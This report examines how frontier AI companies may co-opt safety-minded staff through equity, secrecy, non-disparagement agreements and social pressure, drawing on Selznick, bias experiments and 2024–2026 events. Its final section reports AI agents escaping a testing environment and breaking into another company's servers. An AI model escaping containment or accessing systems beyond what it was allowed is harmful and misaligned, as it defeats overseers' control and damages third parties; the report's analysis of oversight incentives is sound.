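# Co-optation of safety-minded insiders in AI companies and government agencies

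## What co-optation means and how to recognise it

Co-optation of safety-minded insiders occurs when an AI company or government agency changes the people who joined it largely to reduce the risks of AI, whether from misuse or from a loss of human control. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, but some insiders work for governments, for instance at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests those models. Insiders hope to steer their organisation from within. Critics expect the organisation to influence them more than they influence it, through pay, secrecy, loyalty to a team and the ordinary wish to think well of one's own choices.

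### The case for going in and the case against

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their work, lists the jobs that attract such people: research on making models do what people intend, research on governance, writing the company's rules for releasing models safely, and security work to prevent model theft. The practical argument for doing this work inside a company is that employees can use stronger models, more computing power and more internal information than outsiders, and work beside the people whose procedures need fixing.

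Companies also copy one another. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within about a year. Employees can also bring about change by objecting. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for staff of frontier companies, describes a group of OpenAI employees who complained about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments from it. 80,000 Hours chose its examples to persuade staff that they have leverage, so the examples can't show how often objections fail. Its career review is more cautious, and advises against making influence over a company's culture a main reason to join.

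A person can think that a company does harm on the whole, and even that the technology has at least a one in ten chance of ending humanity's future, and still judge that their particular job lowers the danger. They may also think that only a company at the frontier can do certain useful things, such as testing the most advanced models and publishing alarming results with some authority. But the company may not do these things if they would cripple its business. Joining in the hope that it will do them anyway is a much shakier plan than joining to do research that helps regardless.

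Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that pays lip service to the danger but employs ten people who take it seriously, and concluded that "Ten is much better than zero". The ten would have little political capital, and would keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Researchers who replied doubted that ten typical safety researchers would achieve much, as opposed to ten exceptionally well-chosen ones. People who keep their positions by never being inconvenient have also already begun to adjust their conduct.

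*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argues that the work of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic does more harm than good. Ellen says they cannot catch up, because other engineers add complexity to the models faster than anyone can find general ways to contain it. Safety techniques also make models easier to sell, and research on dangerous capabilities may give colleagues ideas. A visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealists and lobby politicians, which Ellen calls safety-washing. Finally, Ellen argues that competition changes the company after people have joined it. Managers can move safety researchers to work they never signed up for, and long hours among colleagues on the same pay are bad for anyone's judgement.

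The objections about complexity and about sales would stand even if co-optation affected no insider's judgment. The objection about long hours and like-minded colleagues is a claim about co-optation, but Ellen's evidence for it is thin. A safety researcher at one company offered to read Ellen's outline of the control problem and never got back to Ellen, which overwork or a polite wish not to read it would also explain.

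Defenders answered in the same discussion that if careful people refuse these jobs, less careful people will take them. 80,000 Hours also defended inside work there, but its career review rejects this argument. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, and that applies to harmful work too. The same reasoning makes a good safety researcher matter more, which supports the defenders' conclusion but weakens their argument for it. Ellen replied that the decision is collective, and that the public would notice if a whole community of worried people stopped endorsing these employers.

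One defender expected whistleblowers to come forward once a company got close to building something dangerous. Ellen thought that would be too late, since the companies would have entrenched their power by then. Neither position settles whether people who have spent years in a company still have the judgement they had when they joined.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave "co-optation" its scholarly meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that built dams and sold electricity in the South. The Authority had a "grass roots" policy of working through local institutions, and Selznick noticed that these were also the institutions with the power to block it. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes his definition of co-optation as the process by which an organisation absorbs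 new elements into its leadership or policy-making structure as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence".

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy or a way to reach the public hands out seats and titles. The newcomers share the responsibility and burdens of power but get little of the power itself. In informal co-optation, the organisation adjusts to pressure from a particular centre of power in the community. A safety team might fit either description. If a company gives its safety researchers a department and a policy document to write, but still releases its models on the date it had already picked, the co-optation is formal. If it delays a release because it fears the researchers will walk out, the co-optation is informal, and the researchers have gained something by being there.

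Selznick's later book on the strategy of the Communist Party describes a situation closer to the insider's own. The party sent members into other organisations to steer them, and Betz notes that a member might come to put the host organisation's interests above the party's. A safety-minded insider faces much the same risk, though not as part of a conspiracy. The party's remedy was to cut members off from outside friends and fill nearly all their time, and a demanding employer does a little of both to its staff unintentionally.

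According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), Selznick's study of the TVA inspired scholars to treat organisations as sites of political struggle between interest groups. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA, traces the agency's early development to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". This view is useful for the AI case because it helps distinguish defeat from co-optation. An insider who argues against a release and loses may still believe everything they believed before.

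Selznick's concept describes what an organisation does with people who might threaten it. For AI insiders, what happens to the people is the more pressing question, so this report uses a narrower definition. Co-optation here means a change in an insider's views or conduct that comes from the organisation's incentives and social pressures rather than from better evidence. The definition includes conduct because it can change while views stay the same. Someone may still think that a pause in AI development would be wise, for example, but stop bringing it up. A rough test for views is to ask whether an equally well-informed person with no stake in the organisation would hold the same ones.

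### Why a changed view proves nothing by itself

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that insiders change their minds "simply because of the influence of those around you". 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal unlikely, since in 2024 it had the impression that the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It also pointed out that colleagues may change an insider's mind with good arguments. This is a serious possibility, because insiders see models and test results that outsiders do not. Anyone who resolved never to move towards their colleagues' views would have to ignore what they learned on the job.

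What insiders learn can also make them more worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies reliably calm their staff's fears. But it is not evidence that the average employee has become more worried, because two dozen people are a small part of the two workforces, and some of them may have been just as alarmed when they joined.

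Averages have a trap of their own, which is that they can move while every individual stands still. A selection effect is a change in a group's average view caused by who joins and who leaves. For any group, between any two dates:

change in average view = learning + co-optation + selection

To see where the terms come from, let A₀ and A₁ be the group's average view at the earlier and later date. Let m₀ and m₁ be the averages at those same dates among the stayers, the people present at both. Then

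A₁ − A₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − m₁)

The difference m₁ − m₀ is how far the stayers changed their minds, through learning and co-optation combined. Selection is the sum of the effect of departures, m₀ − A₀, and the effect of arrivals, A₁ − m₁.

Support for a pause can fall within a company without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 staff favour a pause, and 30 of them leave, along with 5 of the other 40. Of the 65 who remain, 30 favour a pause, so support has dropped from 60% to 46%. If the company then fills the 35 vacancies and 10 of the new hires favour a pause, support falls to 40%.

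Another company might also start with 60 supporters among 100 staff and fall to 46% because 14 supporters change their minds and nobody leaves. An outsider who has only the two staff surveys from each company cannot tell the two companies apart. Even where minds changed, 9 of the 14 might have seen a result that would have persuaded anybody, which leaves 5 for co-optation to explain. Opposing influences can also cancel out. If new evidence raises support for a pause by ten points while social pressure lowers it by ten, the surveys show no change.

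Selective hiring can shift a company's internal debate as much as persuasion can, even though it changes no one's mind. One reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that a company might conclude that people worried about AI risk constantly cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Selective hiring and persuasion need different responses, because neither protecting insiders' judgement nor reforming hiring policy would solve both problems.

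### Signs that separate the explanations

Outsiders who cannot tell whether an insider has learned something or been co-opted tend to discount everything that insider says. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that few people really trust the AI industry "or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it". They suspect that an insider's reassurances are paid for and that their warnings are marketing. Outsiders can check four things before dismissing an insider, and all four work better when the insider published their views before joining, because those views serve as a baseline.

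Timing is the easiest sign to check. If someone's view changed because they learned something, the change should follow new evidence, such as a bad test result or an experiment that went better than expected, and informed people elsewhere should change their views at about the same time. A view that softens after a promotion or a grant of company stock, when there is little new research, points to co-optation. Selection shifts the group's average view suddenly, when many people leave or are hired, while each person's own view stays the same. Salary and access to secret models both start on the first day, so a change during the first year could reflect either co-optation or learning. Comparing insiders with outside testers who see the same models but own no shares helps to tell the two apart.

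When insiders change their minds, their reasons are more informative if they are new. Suppose someone knew before joining that rivals would press on if their company stopped, and thought this a poor excuse. If they find it convincing a year later, though they have learned nothing new about the rivals, something other than evidence probably changed their mind. The case that an insider has learned something is much stronger if they can point to a particular experiment and persuade a sceptic with no stake, but secrecy often prevents this because the experiment may be confidential. Sometimes every argument an insider hears is sound, but colleagues supply only the ones that favour the company. If a fair sample of arguments would have left the insider with a different view, that is closer to co-optation than to learning, however reasonable each step felt. An insider's sincere report that money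 never crosses their mind (the dispute over equity is largely about this) is also weak evidence, because people do not notice most of what sways them.

Another sign is whether insiders are willing to make sacrifices. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that senior staff signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. A slowdown could well reduce the value of their own shares, so the letter is evidence that they have not all been co-opted. The evidence is weaker because a slowdown that binds every company leaves each one's position against its rivals roughly where it was. Asking one's own employer to stop alone would be a greater sacrifice. Selznick made the related point that people feel brave when they defy remote enemies to the applause of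 their friends, but conformity is relative to the circle one lives in. For an insider, the telling sacrifice is accepting the disapproval of immediate colleagues. Making a sacrifice is evidence against co-optation, but declining to make one is poor evidence for it, since a person who has honestly concluded that the risks are smaller has no reason to do so.

A view that came from pressure rather than evidence should fade after someone leaves, but this is hard to check because many former staff don't share their views. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts not to criticise an employer. Many people stay quiet even without a contract. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employer insufficiently cautious, and reported that most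 had not directly criticised it afterwards. Another participant in that discussion counted about six people who did criticise OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. So silence after a resignation is compatible with almost any opinion. People who leave can also come under new social pressure, for example from colleagues in a group that campaigns against the companies, so any change of view after joining such a group needs the same four checks.

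## Equity and pay

Money is the easiest pressure on insiders to measure. Frontier AI companies pay high salaries, but the largest sums come from equity, a share in the company's value that staff receive as part of their pay. The scale became clear in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each, and its legal filings allow a rough estimate of what its staff owned.

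### How staff come to own part of the company

Companies usually grant equity as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed at the start, so it gains value as the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share at a later date. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, the average option was worth about $80.

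These awards vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments for as long as they stay. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, is a public example because US executives must report their trades in their employer's shares. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) reports that a quarter of his option on 14 million shares vested on 18 April 2025, and that another forty-eighth vests each month if he still works there. On 27 November 2026 Rao bought 830,000 shares at the option price of $1.299 each and sold them for $90 or more each, a gain of about $74 million before tax.

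By then 31 of the 48 monthly portions had vested. At the same share price, Rao would receive about $26 million for each further month of work, and would have given up about $440 million by leaving that day. Few employees hold grants this large, and Rao runs the company's finances rather than its safety work. But technology companies commonly vest grants over four years, with nothing until the end of the first year. An employee with a $4 million grant on those terms would get $1 million after a year and then about $83,000 a month.

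Equity that vests monthly gives a worried employee a reason to put off resigning, because another instalment is always due the next month. Employees should be able to keep vested equity when they leave, but OpenAI previously threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

Before an IPO, even vested shares are hard to turn into cash. Companies get around this with tender offers, in which the company or a group of investors offers to buy shares from staff at a set price. In 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). In earlier rounds, worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, OpenAI brought in outside buyers such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank.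 According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026.

Anthropic was planning a tender offer in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but staff sold less than that. 金融界 suggested that some staff expected a better price after the IPO, and the IPO did value the company higher, at $1.5 trillion.

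Tender offers can make staff more independent, because the money from selling shares doesn't depend on the company's future, and somebody with a few million dollars can afford to resign on principle. Employees who choose not to sell may do so because they already believe in the company. This makes surveys hard to interpret. If the staff with the most shares were also the least worried about risk, their confidence might have led them to keep the shares, rather than the shares making them confident.

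Averages also overstate what a typical employee has. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put the staff's equity at $232 billion, or about $44 million each for roughly 5,300 employees. The calculation in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies all outstanding options and restricted stock units by $83. It does not subtract the roughly $5 billion that staff would have to pay for their options. A few early employees also pull the average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the median somewhere near $10 million.

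Co-founders have far more equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the company's filing that each owns about 1.4% of it. At the IPO price, that stake is worth nearly $20 billion. One of them, Chris Olah, leads the company's research on how models work internally, so safety research doesn't necessarily come with a smaller stake.

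Sums like these also change who applies. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before an IPO. The article also cites a source who said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. If Amodei is right, such hires could make the workforce less worried about AI risk on average.

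### What a stake costs someone who speaks up

Suppose an employee argues for delaying a profitable release. Winning the argument might cost them money, and the expected loss is

p × d × V

where V is the value of their stake, d is the share of the company's value that the delay would destroy, and p is the chance that their own advocacy decides the matter. The values of d and p below are only for illustration.

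| Person | V | d | p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $5 million | 20% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Employee with the average Anthropic stake | $44 million | 20% | 1% | $88,000 |
| Leader | $5 billion | 20% | 50% | $500 million |
| Anthropic co-founder | $19.9 billion | 20% | 50% | about $2 billion |

Somebody with $5 million would barely notice losing $10,000, and would probably pay that much to prevent a disaster they believed in. A possible fall in the share price therefore gives ordinary staff little reason to act against their own judgement. If their equity sways them, it must do so mainly by changing what they believe. Leaders also have a direct motive, because they risk a tenth of their stake while the employee risks a five-hundredth. An extra $500 million may not change how a billionaire lives, but it lets them spend more on their causes.

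The value of p depends on how a company shares out power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. On those matters they can outvote all other shareholders combined, so employees have to rely on persuasion or the threat to leave. But a trust chooses most of the board, and Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested". The company evidently thinks a financial stake could affect the judgement of the people who oversee it.

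Wishful thinking does little harm to an employee whose opinion rarely decides anything. They lose almost nothing by wrongly believing that the next model is safe, because the company would release it anyway, and the belief makes them feel better about their job and their shares.

Employees with the same stake on paper do not all face the same loss. If the share price fell by 20% from $83, an option to buy at $2.91 would lose 21% of its value. An option to buy at $60 would lose 72%, falling from $23 to $6.40. A recent hire with options like these has less to lose in total, but a bad quarter could erase most of it.

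The formula also leaves out the risk of being fired. Someone with $2 million of unvested equity who sees a 5% chance that managers will push them out for making trouble has an expected loss of $100,000, ten times that of the employee in the table. This gives ordinary staff a direct motive to keep quiet or to stay, which would co-opt their conduct rather than their opinions.

Defenders of equity can point out that d is sometimes negative. A company whose model caused a serious accident would face lawsuits and lose customers, so its shareholders have a financial reason to prevent one. That reason is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and it gives shareholders no extra motive to prevent the worst outcomes, in which nobody would be left to own shares. It also does little to stop a company from taking a small risk of disaster for a large and likely profit.

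### Experiments on financial interest and judgement

Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested whether owning something can change a person's beliefs when the direct incentive is close to zero. Before the 2015 election, they randomly assigned 1,345 Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, worth about $100 at most, which they were paid to trade for up to seven weeks. Jha and Shayo sent no political messages, but those who received assets became about five percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

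Jha and Shayo concluded that no direct material motive explained the shift. Even if the election could have wiped out a $100 holding, and one voter had a one in a million chance of deciding it, the expected loss would have been a hundredth of a cent. Instead, the people with assets became less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of what conflict could do to the economy.

This is the closest match to the situation of an ordinary AI employee, who owns a stake but can hardly affect its value. The participants may have changed their votes because they learned something, though. People who follow the market may discover true things about the cost of war, much as staff who own shares may learn true things about their company's business. But owning shares draws attention to some facts, such as revenue and rivals' progress, and not to others that matter as much. Most of the Israeli participants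 would have voted the same way without the assets, and it is unclear whether effects would be larger at an AI company. Insiders have thousands of times as much money at stake, but many of them had thought about AI risk for years before they joined, so they should be harder to sway than the average voter.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments on how people judge what is fair. Pairs of students read the same documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for small amounts of real money. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for an accurate guess. On average, students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher than those on the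 driver's side, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher.

In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $6,900 for these students, compared with about $18,600 for those who knew their side from the start. Only 6% of the pairs who learned their side late failed to settle, compared with 28% of the others. Knowing their interest seems to bias people mainly while they are taking in the evidence.

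Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, found a similar pattern in advisers who chose which of two investments to recommend to a client and earned a commission for recommending one of them. Advisers recommended that investment more often if they learned about the commission before comparing the two than if they learned about it afterwards. If they had simply been dishonest, the order would have made no difference. Those who knew early had a chance to persuade themselves that the investment was good.

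Many safety-minded insiders formed their views on AI risk before they had any stake, like the students who read the documents before learning which side they were on. But they judge every new model and test result after they have a stake. If the experiments carry over, insiders should keep their general views while concluding, release after release, that the new model is safe enough. An outside observer might then see no change in someone's stated beliefs, even though their decisions had shifted a good deal. However, the experiments used small sums and lasted about an hour, and the participants had no colleagues to correct them and no reputation to protect.

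Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied a job closer to that of a safety evaluator. Participants valued a company that was for sale, some as auditors for the buyer and others as auditors for the seller. The seller's auditors gave higher values than the buyer's, even in private estimates that they were paid to make accurate, so the auditors apparently believed their own biased figures. An earlier article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), described a test with 139 working auditors. They were on average 30% more likely to accept a company's accounts when they imagined being hired by the company than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

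These auditors owned no shares, but working for one side was enough to bias them despite their professional training. This suggests that an AI company's safety staff could still favor the company even if it took away their equity.

### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the work on AI risk, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a post announcing the move, he wrote that he thought no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than humans. He promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

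A reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all, since he might one day have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The reader thought people in such jobs should make sure this conclusion would not cost them huge sums. Ideally, the reader added, they would also sell their shares in other AI companies, although they have much less influence over the value of those.

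An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that it hardly affects their own decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity without much difficulty, could not remember thinking about its value while arguing internally for something commercially costly, and would try harder to reduce their tax bill if money drove them. They thought social and professional surroundings distort people's judgement far more, and said the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters about ten times as much.

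Another reader objected that this kind of self-report is weak evidence. The experiments support the objection, since participants who were paid to be accurate still gave biased answers. The employee's behaviour is better evidence than their memory of what they were thinking, but it mostly shows that they don't care much about personal wealth. That doesn't rule out bias, since the Israeli voters did not have to be greedy to change their votes.

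The employee also argued that giving up their own shares would change little, because they already wanted Anthropic to succeed for the sake of their colleagues' donations. This is a good argument that refusing equity wouldn't remove the bias, but it implies a much larger bias than the one from the employee's own shares. Fore reported that the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity could come to more than $100 billion. If an employee cares about those donations as much as about their own money, V in the formula becomes $100 billion, and a 1% chance of a 20% loss gives an expected loss of $200 million instead of $10,000.

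An altruistic employee is right to count lost donations as a cost of slowing down. But the donations don't affect whether a model is dangerous, so it would be co-optation if the prospect of losing them made the employee think the model safer than it is.

Nobody in the exchange had a measurement showing that social ties bias insiders more than shares do. The auditor experiments make it plausible, but that would not make equity harmless. One participant accepted that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing is probably worse than holding equity, and concluded that staff should refuse equity and also plan for how to handle the social pressure. That seems right to me as far as it goes, because it is much easier to give up shares than friends.

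Participants also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a safety researcher's warning more credible. A researcher with shares who calls for a delay is arguing against their own financial interest, and can tell colleagues that they will all lose money together. Outsiders who suspect that the warning is marketing rarely see it that way. One reader therefore thought that staff who speak to the public should be visibly free of financial interests, even if staff with shares are more persuasive inside the company.

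Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He distinguished biased judgement from the simpler problem that what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He thought refusing equity would go far towards solving both, although fear of losing a cash salary can also keep people from raising objections. But he would not casually turn down that much money. He wanted to be able to donate it, and he also valued security, freedom later in his career and being able to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

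He was unsure what the general rule should be. Companies could pay all staff, or only safety staff, a comparable amount in cash. If companies did neither, safety staff who voluntarily gave up their equity would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose capabilities work instead. This is a serious objection to relying on personal sacrifice, and it grows stronger as the shares become more valuable.

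Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now, if he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. He might later sell it or give it up. He recognized that he would have a conflict of interest in the meantime, because staying would earn him the equity.

The weakness of this plan is that waiting makes the decision harder. Each month of vesting adds to what an employee would have to give up, and the rise in Anthropic's valuation from at least $350 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November multiplied that amount. An employee who reconsiders later will also have spent longer judging the evidence as a shareholder. Employees would avoid at least part of this problem if they set their conditions for selling before the first shares vest and told someone outside the company what those conditions are.

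## Secrecy and contracts that limit speech

Insiders may tell a friend outside the company under what conditions they would sell their shares or resign, but later be unable to say whether those conditions have been met, because the relevant facts, such as a worrying test result, are usually confidential. Companies use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from sharing private information. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which restrict even criticism based only on public facts.

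### How secrecy affects the people who keep it

Secrecy can affect insiders in three ways. The most obvious is that it stops them from speaking, and fear of punishment is only part of the reason. Daniel Ellsberg was a military analyst who in 1971 gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, an essay on his website, he described officials who knew that a dangerous secret was being kept from Congress or the public rather than from an enemy. Most still said nothing, because they had come to feel that telling secrets was disloyal.

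Secrecy also stops insiders from testing their views on outsiders. A safety researcher who thinks an odd test result is harmless can't show it to a friend at a university to see whether the friend agrees. Only colleagues can check the reasoning, and most of them also own shares in the company and want the release to go well.

Insiders learn to discount people who lack their information, and this is the effect they are least likely to notice. Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger about it in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would at first be exhilarated, and then feel like a fool for about two weeks for having written about these subjects for years without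 the secret files. After that, he would forget he had ever lacked the information and think everyone who still lacked it was a fool.

Ellsberg told Kissinger it would take him two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong and leaves a great deal out. Until then, whenever he listened to an expert without clearances, he would have to wonder whether the expert would give the same advice knowing what Kissinger knew. This would be so tiring that he would stop listening. He would also have to mislead such people about what he knew, and so would start to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe. Ellsberg warned him that he risked becoming "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world.

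Ellsberg's story is fairly weak evidence. He published it more than thirty years after the conversation and based the warning on his own career. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review in The Nation, praised the memoir but cautioned that his understanding of his relations with other people was open to question. The warning may also apply less to AI companies, because they often release a secret model within months, while government secrets can last for decades.

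Still, staff at AI companies have good reason to feel better informed than outsiders. Someone who has used an unreleased model is right to discount a professor's claim that AI can't do some task if the claim is based on last year's models. But an argument about how competition affects companies, or about who should decide on a release, hardly depends on the newest test results. Insiders can ask which secret fact would change the outsider's conclusion. If they can't think of one, their extra information is no reason to dismiss the argument.

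Insiders who discount outsiders' views do not necessarily become more favourable to their employer. Staff who have seen an alarming unreleased model may dismiss calm outsiders as quickly as other staff dismiss worried ones. Both groups then rely on their colleagues' opinions, which makes any shared bias harder to correct.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a claim on its profits. The terms of those units required people who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader of the terms might not have expected it to contain anything else.

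The document OpenAI sent was much broader. It included promises not to recruit OpenAI's staff or interfere with its business, and a non-disparagement clause. According to Piper's summary, reproduced in Willison (2024), departing employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

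Departing employees also had little time to get advice. Business Insider, reporting on a second Vox story, wrote that OpenAI gave some of them seven days to sign and resisted when at least two asked for longer. OpenAI could also punish former staff without cancelling their units, because they could sell them only at sales the company organised, and it could exclude them from those sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company when he left in April 2024. According to The Decoder, he said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He said the equity he was giving up by refusing was "at least" 85% of his family's net worth. He still had a duty to protect OpenAI's confidential information, so he could not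 necessarily give the private facts that would persuade someone else to share his concerns.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the day after the first Vox story. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to staff for the language, which had been standard since 2019, and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company these powers over equity. He may not have read them closely, but somebody at OpenAI had designed the terms and several people had applied them for years.

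OpenAI never carried out the threat, which matters because nobody lost their savings. But a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. As with being fired, the loss would fall on whoever speaks, however little influence they have over the company's decisions.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. People who had refused, such as Kokotajlo, could therefore keep their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former staff from the clauses. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Sceptics noted that this was hard to check, because anyone OpenAI had not released still couldn't say so.

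### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days. He confirmed that the company had routinely put such clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity.

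Severance pay is usually extra money that a company offers a departing employee, so someone who turns it down keeps everything they have already earned. OpenAI, by contrast, threatened to take away pay that people had already worked for. Either arrangement can still keep a critic quiet, and outsiders who don't know about the agreement will misread the silence.

McCandlish wrote that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. People who had signed one were free to say so, and the company would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns. That left some doubt about whether it would enforce the clauses against criticism on other subjects, such as lobbying or the treatment of staff. In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement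 clause it offered would allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause.

Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company, and many of its staff had joined for that reason. Its early use of these clauses probably reflected standard legal paperwork more than a plan to silence critics. But its safety-minded founders copied ordinary corporate contract terms that worked against their stated purpose, and the company began removing them only after the scandal at OpenAI.

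### Limits on people who still work there

Current employees face milder limits, but these affect more people. Companies commonly review research before staff publish it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more say over what was appropriate. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024 (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him.

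Reviewers can co-opt a researcher's conduct without ever rejecting a paper. A researcher who expects a topic to cause six weeks of argument may choose an easier one, and after a few years may be an expert on the topics the company is comfortable with.

Staff can negotiate some of these limits in advance. Carlsmith had published long essays on the dangers of AI before Anthropic hired him, and a writer in that position has the most bargaining power before accepting the job. The most important terms are whether reviewers can remove opinions as well as confidential facts, how quickly they must reply, and whether the author may say publicly that reviewers cut something. If the author can't disclose cuts, readers can't tell whether the author has changed their mind or stopped getting permission to publish.

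### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing reports that it may have limited the independent audit. Three days later Altman publicly backed the idea of giving outside evaluators "employee-like access".

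On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had previously led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

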